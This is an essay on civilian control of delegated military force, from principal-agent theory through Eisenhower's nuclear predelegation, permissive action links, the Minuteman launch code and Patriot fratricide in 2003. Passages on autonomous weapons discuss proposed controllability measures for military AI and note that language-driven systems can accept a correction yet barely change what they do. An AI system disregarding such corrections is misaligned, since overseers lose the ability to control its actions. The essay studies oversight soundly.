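# Civilian Oversight and the Delegation of Autonomy to Weapons

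## How political leaders delegate force and lose sight of it

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected leaders, not officers, decide when a state uses force and for what purpose. Because presidents, cabinets and legislatures cannot carry out those decisions themselves, they delegate them to defence ministries, armed services, intelligence agencies and companies. With each task they also hand over some judgement about how to do it. Militaries now pass part of that judgement on to software that finds, ranks or attacks targets. Much of this delegation happens well below the political level. An engineer who sets a confidence threshold, a programme office that accepts a test result and a commander who switches a system to a faster mode together determine how far a weapon operates without a person.

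Political scientists analyse such arrangements with principal-agent theory, which they borrowed from economics. A principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee. The agent usually knows things about its own conduct or the job that the principal does not, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. Agents may use this gap to pursue their own aims, but conduct can also drift from what the principal intended without anyone disobeying. Useful questions about any weapon are therefore what leaders delegated, what they knew, which check existed and whether it worked.

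### The chain from voters to the machine

In a democracy, the public delegates government to elected leaders, who delegate the use of force to the military. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* calls this structure nested delegation. For weapons, the delegation has more steps. Voters elect a legislature and a president, or a parliament that supports a cabinet. These leaders give money and authority to a defence secretary, who directs the commanders who use weapons and the programme offices that buy them. Programme offices hire contractors, who write the software. Operators receive the finished system with a manual and rules of engagement, and the machine then acts within whatever limits everyone above it has left in place. Most of these parties are both principal and agent. A programme office, for example, answers to the defence secretary and supervises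 a contractor who knows the code far better than it does.

Principal-agent theory only partly fits this chain of delegation. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a study of public agencies that adopt AI, the theory assumes a single principal who sets the terms and holds the bargaining power. Agencies that depend on an outside vendor's tools often lack that power. And the American military has two principals, the president and Congress.

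Scholars have generally expected an armed service to gain freedom when the president and Congress disagree, because it can play one against the other. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) examined three Air Force cases and found that this does not reliably happen. In 2013 the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, and President Obama supported the plan. Congress forbade it in a law that was specific, immediate, lasting and easy to enforce through the budget, so the Air Force had to keep the aircraft. The law that created the Space Force in 2019 also went against the Air Force's wishes. But it was only seven short pages, with distant deadlines and few details, so the Air Force could build the new service largely as it liked. Three cases from one service cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that the wording of an instruction matters at least as much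 as the number of people giving it.

### Three grades of weapon autonomy

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, classifies weapons by what their operators do. The definitions are in its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023.

An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon can do the same, but an operator can watch and halt its engagements. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many "fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous, because a person picks the target and the missile steers itself there. People in the field often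 describe these three grades as having a human out of the loop, on the loop and in the loop, respectively.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. A crude device that attacks any radar transmitter it detects can count as autonomous, while a missile with sophisticated image recognition can count as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target. The boundaries are debatable, since someone has to judge how broad a "specific target group" can be before the operator is no longer really selecting targets, and an operator with a halt button can supervise very little of an engagement that lasts two seconds. A weapon's classification also helps determine whether senior officials must review it before it is developed and fielded. The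 directive covers only weapons, so it excludes decision-support software, which proposes targets for people to approve, however heavily a commander relies on its proposals.

### What superiors cannot see

A principal may be unable to observe what the agent does, a problem known as hidden action. For example, a minister may order operators to check every target that the software proposes, but be unable to see that they click through the list under time pressure. Economists call an unobserved agent's temptation to cut corners *moral hazard*.

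Hidden knowledge is a gap in information that exists before the agent acts. For example, a contractor may know that its recognition software fails in heavy rain, while the official who signs for the software does not. This creates a risk of *adverse selection*, which means choosing a bad agent because good and bad ones look alike. Military advice has a similar weakness. *Agency Theory*, an essay on civil-military relations in Africa, compares relying on that advice to relying on a mechanic who earns more from the costlier repair. Officers who would rather avoid an operation have a reason to overstate what it would require.

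Instructions are also incomplete, because no order can cover everything, and somebody has to fill the gaps. A naval commander may have orders to protect a convoy but no guidance about an unlit fishing boat that approaches at night. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that each of the four US services fills these gaps according to its own culture, so the same policy can be carried out differently in each service without any intent to evade it.

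Software changes who decides what a vague order means, and when. An order can leave the word "hostile" undefined, and a lieutenant will interpret it on the spot. Code needs a numerical threshold, which a programmer sets months earlier, perhaps without recognising it as a choice about whom to kill. No politician hears of that choice because it looks to them like an engineering detail.

### Feaver's model of obedience

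*Armed Servants* (2003), by the political scientist Peter Feaver, is the most influential application of principal-agent theory to the armed forces. It treats civil-military relations as a game in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do.

Civilians move first, by choosing how closely to monitor the military. They can leave it alone on the understanding that it behaves, screen the officers they promote, rely on journalists and rival services to report trouble, carry out audits and demand regular reports, or take authority back altogether. Intrusive methods require more time, expertise and goodwill. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) explains in a short account of the model that the greater these demands are, the less intrusive the monitoring is likely to be.

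The military then chooses whether to "work" or to "shirk". Working means doing what civilians asked and, if they said how, doing it that way. Shirking means doing anything else, not just being lazy. A general who energetically pursues a goal that civilians did not set is shirking. So is a staff that tries to block a policy by inflating an estimate, delaying or leaking to the press.

Finally, civilians who discover shirking choose whether to punish it. They can cut budgets, force an officer to retire at a lower rank, use military courts, rebuke the officer or monitor more closely. Most principal-agent theory assumes that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish the agent. Feaver does not, because punishing a popular general can hurt a weak president more than the general.

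A simple inequality captures the agent's side of the game. Let *g* be what the agent gains by departing from instructions, *F* the penalty, and *p* the probability that the principal detects the departure. An agent who weighs only these things complies when

p × F ≥ g

Suppose an agent gains 2 from not complying and faces a penalty of 10 if detected, measured in the same unit. It complies if the probability of detection is at least 2/10, or 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, the expected penalty is 3, which exceeds the gain, so the agent complies. If secrecy lowers the probability to 0.1, the expected penalty falls to 1 and the agent stops complying, though neither its character nor the rules have changed. To restore compliance at that level of secrecy, civilians would have to double the penalty to 20 or halve the gain to 1.

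Feaver's doubt about punishment adds another factor. If civilians punish only half of the departures they detect, the expected penalty is p × 0.5 × 10, and the agent complies only when the probability of detection reaches 0.4. A probability of 0.3 is no longer enough. Owens reports Feaver's view that President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, a war hero, taught a generation of officers to expect punishment, and that this expectation weakened in the 1990s under President Clinton. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare MacArthur's insubordination with General Colin Powell's success in blocking Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Both presidents knew what the officer was doing, but Truman dismissed MacArthur and Clinton kept Powell, so detection alone cannot explain the difference.

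The numbers above are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real ones. This is a weakness of the model too, because researchers mostly infer what officers expected from how they behaved, which makes the explanation hard to refute. Better monitoring also does not stop leaders and officers from acting strategically. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect officers who see new monitoring technology reduce their autonomy to bargain harder over the resources a president commits to a crisis.

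The inequality also applies only to agents who know they are departing from instructions. The programmer who picked a number for "hostile" gained nothing by it and had nothing to hide, so no penalty would have prevented that choice. Someone with political authority would have had to learn that there was a choice to make.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways that legislatures find out what agencies do, and scholars still use its names for them. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, through hearings, audits and reports. In *fire-alarm* oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating the law's purpose and seek a remedy. Fire alarms take little effort from legislators,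 who need to act only when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz found fire alarms the more prominent method in Congress, but *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) reports that later research found police patrols becoming more common in domestic policy.

Fire-alarm oversight depends on someone who notices the harm, knows which agency caused it and is free to say so. Classification makes all three less likely. The people attacked with a secret weapon mostly live abroad, have no representative in Congress and may never learn what hit them. An engineer who doubts the software risks prosecution for discussing it. Interest groups cannot campaign over a programme they have not heard of. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, contrasts the F-22 fighter, whose manufacturers could lobby in public, with intelligence satellites, whose makers must lobby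 behind closed doors. Even public lobbying is a poor way for Congress to learn that a weapon misidentifies people, because manufacturers lobby to protect the weapon's funding.

In the worked example, suppose that official audits catch one departure in ten and complaints from outsiders catch another two, so the probability of detection is 0.3. Once the government classifies the programme, the complaints stop and the probability falls to 0.1. The agent's best choice then changes from complying to departing, even though the auditors work as hard as before.

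Legislators do sometimes learn of secret programmes, usually through a leak. Articles in the *New York Times* in late 1974, alleging that the CIA had spied inside the United States, led to the first serious congressional investigations of the intelligence agencies. In the 1980s members of the National Security Council's staff ran a private organisation to support rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had restricted such aid. Johnson relates that they denied its existence when they met the leaders of the intelligence committees in person, and that a Middle Eastern newspaper exposed the affair in 1986. The legislators had asked the right question, but they had no independent way to check the answer.

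Secrecy only partly explains why Congress's routine oversight of intelligence is weak. Zegart, who interviewed more than eighty officials, legislators and staff, puts much of the blame on Congress. Only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had worked in an intelligence agency. In 2005, the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Voters do not reward the work, and one former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee estimated that learning the basics took up half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. The armed services committees are better placed because typically a third or more of their members have served in the military, but military service does not necessarily give them experience with machine learning.

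AI adds a second layer of opacity. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes classified decisions that outsiders cannot see, made using AI systems whose reasoning even their programmers cannot follow. An overseer with full clearance may read the file and still not learn why the software recommended a strike. Deeks adds that this matters even when officials act in good faith, because secrecy also hides sloppiness and groupthink.

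### Competence against control

Governments mostly cannot respond to all this by keeping weapons software in their own hands, because the people who know how to write it work for companies. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state in this position can have a good deal of either competence or control, but cannot maximise both. Highly competent suppliers are hard to control because they know more than the officials who supervise them and have other customers. Tight control slows suppliers down or drives them away, so the state benefits less from their competence.

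Which way governments lean depends, in this theory, on how fast technology is changing and how intense the rivalry between states is. Johansen and Kruck trace four periods in American policy on autonomous weapons:

| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Government and firms pool their research |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines with little enforcement |
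| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Government builds expertise of its own |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Binding rules with monitoring and sanctions |

No arrangement lasted, because each drew complaints that led to its replacement. In the period of voluntary guidelines, the Army launched Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and treated its main contractor, Boeing, almost as a partner. The Pentagon's leadership then struggled to oversee Boeing, whose staff were more numerous and more skilled than the government's. The Army restructured the programme several times before it was cancelled. When the government tried to build its own expertise, companies could outbid it for talent.

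The pattern is plausible, but it is based on one country and on periods whose boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. For example, Johansen and Kruck count Directive 3000.09 among the measures of the mid to late 2010s, though the Pentagon issued it in 2012, well inside their period of voluntary guidelines. The underlying dilemma does not depend on the dates. A defence secretary who wants the best targeting software has to buy it from people whose work few in the department can check, and those suppliers have their own views on how the department should use it.

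### When the last agent is a machine

Every means of control in Feaver's model depends on the consequences the agent expects for itself. An officer can fear a court martial or hope for promotion, but a weapon's software can do neither, so *F* is zero in the inequality above and no level of detection will secure compliance. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a faulty system, but the prospect of either does not deter it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) sorts the usual tools for managing agents into incentives before the task, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards, and notes that economists and lawyers developed these tools for human beings.

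People therefore have to exercise control at other points. Designers can make some actions impossible. Testers can find out how the weapon behaves in rain, under jamming or against decoys before anyone relies on it. Commanders can restrict it to a certain area, period or type of target, and an operator can keep the means to shut it down. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes versions of these controls for more capable military AI. A system would pause for new authorisation after a fixed number of irreversible actions, and it would switch to a predefined safe state if measures of human control fell too low. Sahoo demonstrates the scheme on an imagined mission with eight drones, so it is still unclear how well it would work in combat.

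The people around the weapon can still be deterred. The inequality still holds for a contractor tempted to hide a fault or a commander tempted to stretch the permitted area. But by the time the weapon fires, the choices that mattered may be years old and spread across several organisations, each with a reason to blame another. Supervising the weapons as they operate cannot make up for this if they are many and fast. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that as people hand over more tasks, they will be unable to supervise everything and will have to trust the system (CNAS 2026).

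There is a serious argument that software is a better agent than a person. Adam Elkus's *Secret Agent Man*, in War on the Rocks, weighs trusting a program against sending frightened 18- and 19-year-olds into combat with rifles. A program does not panic or seek revenge, and a programmer can write it to make only choices that someone anticipated. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Software can also reduce hidden action. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas an AI system can record what information it used and which options it rejected.

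The strength of this argument depends on the limit. Software probably does follow limits such as "do not fire outside these coordinates" or "stop after thirty minutes" more reliably than a tired soldier, because they translate almost perfectly into code. "Do not attack civilians" can't be coded this way because the weapon must first recognise a civilian, which it can only do by statistical guess. Elkus concedes that a rigidly scripted program may do worse than a flexible one in situations its designer never imagined. Newer systems that interpret orders in ordinary language weaken the argument further, since they can accept a correction and barely change what they do. A log helps only if somebody with clearance, time and technical skill reads it.

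### The case for looking less closely

Not everyone agrees that civilians should supervise the military more closely. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, whose book *The Soldier and the State* (1957) dominated the subject for decades, recommended *objective control*. Civilians decide policy and leave military matters to a professional officer corps, while the officers stay out of politics and serve any legitimate government. Huntington expected this bargain to produce both obedience and victory. On this view, civilian meddling loses wars, a lesson that many American officers drew from Vietnam. For autonomous weapons, objective control would let people who understand air defence choose when to use an automatic mode. That is sensible, because a minister who insisted on approving each missile interception would get people killed.

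The historical record gives Huntington limited support. Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt interfered constantly with their generals and won. Feaver finds that American civilians intruded on military affairs throughout the Cold War, which the United States also won. The bargain also requires a recognisable line between policy and professional detail, which is difficult to draw here. The confidence threshold for firing a weapon determines how many mistaken deaths a government will accept in exchange for speed, so setting it is a political decision even though it looks like professional detail. On such decisions, in Feaver's phrase, "civilians have the right to be wrong", but they cannot exercise that right unless someone tells them the setting exists.

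Some leaders prefer not to know how the force they delegate is used. When the director of the CIA tried to give Senator John Stennis, one of the agency's chief overseers, a full account of its foreign operations in 1973, Stennis cut him off: "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" Johnson tells the story as typical of its time, but the incentive remains. A leader who does not know can take credit for success and deny responsibility for failure. Such a leader does not fit well with Feaver's model, which assumes that civilians want to detect departures from their wishes and are held back only by the burden of monitoring. When the leader prefers not to detect them, it is hard to say that the agent is shirking at all. The voters are then the ones who lack information, and more reports to the leader will not inform them.

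## Nuclear weapons, 1953 to 1977: advance permission to fire, and the locks that followed

American civilians at first controlled nuclear weapons by physically holding them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so officers would have had to get a bomb from the commission before using it. The armed services objected that they could not be ready for war while another agency held the weapons, and they gradually gained custody. By 1959, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the department had full custody of all the weapons at Army, Navy and Air Force storage sites.

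In the autumn of 1953 the Eisenhower administration decided to rely on nuclear weapons against all but minor aggression, partly to save money and manpower. By June 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were recommending a stockpile of 51,000 to 73,000 warheads within ten years. Weapons were spread across bases abroad and Soviet bombers could reach Washington, so the president had to decide what a commander should do if an attack came and nobody could contact the White House.

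### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower's answer was predelegation, or permission to fire given in advance. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* (1956) reserved for the president the decision on what to authorise in advance. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against air attack on the United States, as Lay recorded two years later in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. A broader authorisation followed on 22 May 1957, with support from diplomats as well as generals. A week earlier, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Smith and Bowie (1957) had advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept plans for predelegation to the head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. Under these plans, he could fire if a nuclear attack cut him off from the president.

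Officials then spent more than two years turning the guidelines into orders. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates Eisenhower's approval to late 1959. The recipients included the heads of SAC, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. What they could do depended on who was attacking what, as a later release by the National Security Archive makes clear:

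| Situation | What a senior commander could do | Duty to consult the president first |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers are approaching, or submarines are about to launch missiles at US territory | Attack them with nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| Soviet forces attack US forces overseas | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |
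| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | The head of SAC could order an attack on Soviet territory | The same |

Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use*, published the general instructions, with some passages still blacked out. The instructions required a threat to US territory or to a "major" American force, to rule out a nuclear reply to a border skirmish. A commander had to judge what counted as major. He also had to judge when to stop trying to telephone Washington, which he could do once further delay endangered his forces. Apart from a reference to missiles, the drafters did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. Burr notes that the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany by conventional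 means.

Eisenhower knew about these risks and worked on the wording himself. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". That December he insisted that the top commanders get his specific approval before passing the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the letter and spirit of the orders. Only six or seven of them were to read the text, and each had to certify that he had shown it to nobody.

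All of these precautions came before any attack. Once a commander had lost contact with Washington, nobody could have corrected his reading of "major", and an audit afterwards would have been of little use. Eisenhower accepted this because he thought the Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction and he trusted the officers he had picked, though nobody knows whether that trust was justified, since no attack came.

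### What the Kennedy administration inherited

In January 1961 Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to Eisenhower, briefed President-elect Kennedy on emergency procedures, according to a summary in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president that month about decisions made in advance, writing that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you".

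Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended updated instructions to President Johnson, who approved them. The National Security Archive describes the updated version as basically the same as the old one.

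Three presidents therefore gave or kept this authority after seeing the arguments against it. An officer who acted within the instructions would have been doing what his principal intended, however dangerous that was, so his action would not have been drift, or shirking in Feaver's sense.

Johnson was well informed about the advance authority to use nuclear weapons, but the public did not know about it, so voters could not hold him to account for it. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him on 22 September to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but the National Security Archive found that Johnson never corrected the record. Scholars first mentioned the instructions in print in the early 1980s.

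It is less certain that the authority stayed with the commanders Eisenhower had given it to. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled in an interview republished by Naked Capitalism (2017) that he had briefed Bundy on the delegation in Bundy's first month in office. According to the site, he said that numerous commanders in the field had the power to start a nuclear war. If theatre commanders did pass the permission down without the president's approval, they broke the limit Eisenhower had set in December 1958, which would be drift in the strict sense. But this account rests on one participant's memory, and the instructions in the presidential files cannot show what officers further down told each other.

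### The Joint Committee's inspection

Congress could find out for itself through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 1946 act had created with nine members from each house, its own expert staff and the power to act on legislation. From 1954 the law also required the Defense Department to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its atomic work. In November and December 1960 a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield inspected 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. McCubbins and Schwartz would call this police-patrol oversight.

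American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. When Congress loosened the rules on sharing nuclear information in 1958, defence officials assured it that they would keep the nuclear parts of weapons separate from allied aircraft and missiles. But the subcommittee found complete weapons already fitted to both. NATO's supreme commander, an American general, had decided in January 1960 to put strike forces on quick-reaction alert, and the arrangement had taken effect in July without anyone telling the committee. Its members wrote of "fictional" custody, because sometimes little more than an American guard beside the aircraft stood between an allied pilot and an American bomb.

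In an internal appraisal from early 1961, which the National Security Archive has published, the State Department remarked that many of the travellers had found what they hoped to find. This warning about motive is reasonable, since the committee saw itself as the champion of civilian control and wanted to widen its influence. But the Defense Department did not dispute the main facts. It argued that an American who controlled the final release still possessed the weapon. Holifield accepted a similar argument for aircraft on the ground but considered it absurd once they had taken off.

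The appraisal also describes a senior diplomat's testimony to Congress in February 1960 as having blurred "as much as possible" the line between actual hostilities and preparations against a surprise attack. The Eisenhower administration also refused to propose a clearer law, arguing that clarity would limit American freedom of action.

The arrangements had drifted beyond what civilian authorities had approved. Congress had not agreed to joint possession, and the secretary of defense had not specifically approved several of the arrangements. According to the department's history of custody, these had gone ahead on the authority of the Joint Chiefs or the NATO commander, who considered them consistent with a broad policy announced in December 1957. Each step could be defended as an application of the policy above it, but the committee complained that no one with political authority had approved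 the result.

The inspection discovered what hearings had missed. The committee recommended a coded lock on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe, and its report reached Washington just as the Kennedy administration was reviewing the whole subject. The department's historians thought the report might have been decisive in the department's loss of control over the weapons. In April 1961 Kennedy approved a new NATO policy. The study behind it recommended that local commanders should not use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president "or those to whom his authority had been transmitted", a phrase that left room for predelegation.

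### How the coded locks worked

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a device that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which Kennedy issued on 6 June 1962, ordered PALs for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, both those in American hands and those meant for allies. An attached study by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, estimated the cost of five programmes of increasing size. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, with completion expected in August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the project the highest national priority.

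Bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock, which had to receive a preset number before the weapon could operate. For bombs that could not easily take one, technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needed to detonate, and keep the plug in a safe that would destroy its contents if someone forced it open. The study had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a missile too small and too likely to be near the front for either method.

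Wiesner listed four purposes for such a lock, in order of difficulty:

1. To stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. To prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
4. To make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

He thought the equipment would probably be decisive against the first danger and would deter the third. It could not fully deal with the fourth, because a captor with time could work around the lock. Some of the first PALs, for example, used four-digit codes, which allow 10,000 combinations. Someone who could try one every ten seconds, with no limit on attempts, would get through all of them in about 28 hours. Later locks accepted any of six different six-digit codes, so that commanders could unlock weapons selectively.

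The most important choice was who would hold the number that opened the lock. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it. In an emergency, a headquarters could even release it to the American custodian at the base. The weapon would then be as ready to fire as it had been before the lock was installed, and under no more control. This was a selling point for officers who worried about speed. It also meant that someone who knew a weapon had a lock still knew very little about who could fire it.

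Predelegation gave commanders permission to fire, while a PAL controlled their ability to do so. The 2026 proposals to bar AI from nuclear launch decisions also concern permission. A commander permitted to fire when no orders came from Washington still needed access to the codes, so a lock that only the president could open would have cancelled the predelegation. A sensible arrangement would have given the codes to no one ranked below the officers who held the authority.

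### Always and never

The military had a serious case against tighter locks. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that serve one aim weaken the other. The Defense Department's historians admitted that quick reaction was "not by any means compatible" with safety and protection against accidental launch.

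A simple calculation shows the trade. Suppose a weapon has *n* independent safeguards. Each opens on a valid order with probability *a*, and each gives way to an unauthorised attempt with probability *u*. Then

P(fires when ordered) = aⁿ and P(fires when not ordered) = uⁿ

Let *a* be 0.99 and *u* be 0.1, both invented figures. With one safeguard, the weapon works 99 per cent of the time when ordered, and one unauthorised attempt in ten succeeds. With three, it works about 97 per cent of the time, and one unauthorised attempt in a thousand succeeds. Most people would think the added safety well worth the lost reliability. A planner who counts on every missile and trusts his own crews may see only the drop of about 2 percentage points in reliability.

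The formula also makes the locks look better than they are, because real safeguards do not fail independently. If a Soviet strike destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, all the locks that depended on it would stay shut together. A force built for retaliation has most reason to fear this failure. Wiesner replied that any place able to receive an order to fire could receive a short number with it, and that the simple hardware would not make the weapons less reliable. His reply is persuasive if an order gets through, but predelegation was meant for the case in which none arrives.

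Officers had made similar arguments about keeping weapons and their parts separate. They said that the Nike Hercules air-defence missile was effective only if some missiles were armed and on their launchers at all times, and that removing a vital part from the larger Thor and Jupiter missiles would delay launch too much. Reviewing the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) agrees with him that the desire for usable weapons overrode concern for their safety, and that secrecy kept the dangers even from presidents and defense secretaries. Bruce Blair's own experience as a missile officer provides the strongest evidence that the demand for weapons to "always" fire when ordered could undo a check meant to ensure that they "never" fired otherwise.

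### Eight zeros

The Minuteman was the main American land-based missile of the period. McNamara's Pentagon deployed 1,000 in silos, which crews controlled from underground launch centres. Kennedy's 1962 order covered only NATO weapons, so it did not apply to Minuteman. In August 1963 officials postponed a decision on locks for the missile until they had a feasibility report, according to the catalogue entry for the Department of Defense's *Permissive Link for Minuteman* (1963).

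The lock at issue was on a launch-centre panel with eight numbered thumbwheels. The crew's launch keys would not work unless the panel supplied a code that "enabled" the missiles. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that SAC had quietly set the code to 00000000 so that the lock could not delay a launch in wartime. He served on a Minuteman crew in the early to mid-1970s, and he recalled that the launch checklist required crews to make sure nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. In January 2004, McNamara told Blair that he had personally seen to the locks' installation. When he learned about the zeros, he said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

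The Air Force denied the story. In a document prepared for Congress in 2014, it stated that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) answered with the service's own manuals. In the 1973 manual, the normal setting of the thumbwheels is 00000000. That alone would not prove his point, because the zeros could have been a resting position that crews replaced with a real code in wartime. The 1978 manual has such a resting position, though with different characters. But the 1978 checklist also has a step for entering an unlock code, while in the 1973 checklist the crew enters no code and only turns the switch.

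SAC's official history for 1977 is even harder to reconcile with the denial. That year SAC installed new panels so that one member of a two-person crew could sleep on duty. According to the history, doing this safely meant removing the enable code from the launch centre and ending the centre's "independent launch capability". From then on, the code would arrive with the order to fire. Before the change, then, crews already had everything they needed to launch. Blair is almost certainly right on the point that matters for civilian control, whether one calls the zeros a code or a switch that nobody had to set. A rule still required the two crew members to watch each other, but Blair says crews often broke it by sleeping.

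His evidence that SAC disobeyed McNamara is weaker, because it rests mainly on McNamara's recollection, some forty years later, of what he had ordered. If McNamara ordered a lock that would keep crews from firing without a code from above, SAC shirked, in Feaver's sense, while appearing to comply. If he ordered only the equipment and left SAC to choose the code, nobody disobeyed, and the gap between his belief and the facts was drift. Either way, he lacked a check he thought he had, and the crews' ability to fire went far beyond predelegation, which had given permission to a few senior commanders but not to officers in a launch centre.

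An inspector could not have discovered the problem by asking whether the locks were in place, because they were. Someone had to ask who knew the number, or watch a crew run through the checklist in an exercise. Thousands of crew members knew the answer, but the subject was secret and they had little reason to think that the defense secretary did not know it too. After Blair left the Air Force in 1974, he wrote to the service and then worked through members of Congress, warning that terrorists might seize a launch centre, and in 1977 he published an article on the danger. SAC changed the panels the same year, but its official history attributes the change to the crews' need for rest.

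## The Patriot air-defence system in 2003: friendly aircraft shot down

Like McNamara with the Minuteman's lock, commanders held mistaken beliefs about Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. His mistake killed nobody because no one ever fired a Minuteman in war, but theirs contributed to the deaths of three airmen in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar. The armed forces call such incidents fratricide.

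### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch screens. It reports to a battalion command post, which coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The classification depends on how the object flies and on whether it sends the right reply to a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should send that reply automatically. A missing reply proves little, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends one.

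The crew's next step depends on the battery's mode, as Hawley (2017), who worked on Patriot as an engineering psychologist from the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, a class that Directive 3000.09 later exempted from senior review for certain defensive uses. The crew can abort a missile in flight, but otherwise has few chances to influence the computer's choices in automatic mode.

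Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. This practice changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception.

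It is unclear how long crews had to decide in 2003. British investigators estimated that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put the time at less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different starting points. The difference matters because a crew might check a second display or call another unit in a minute, but can do little in ten seconds except agree with the computer.

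### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried it, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

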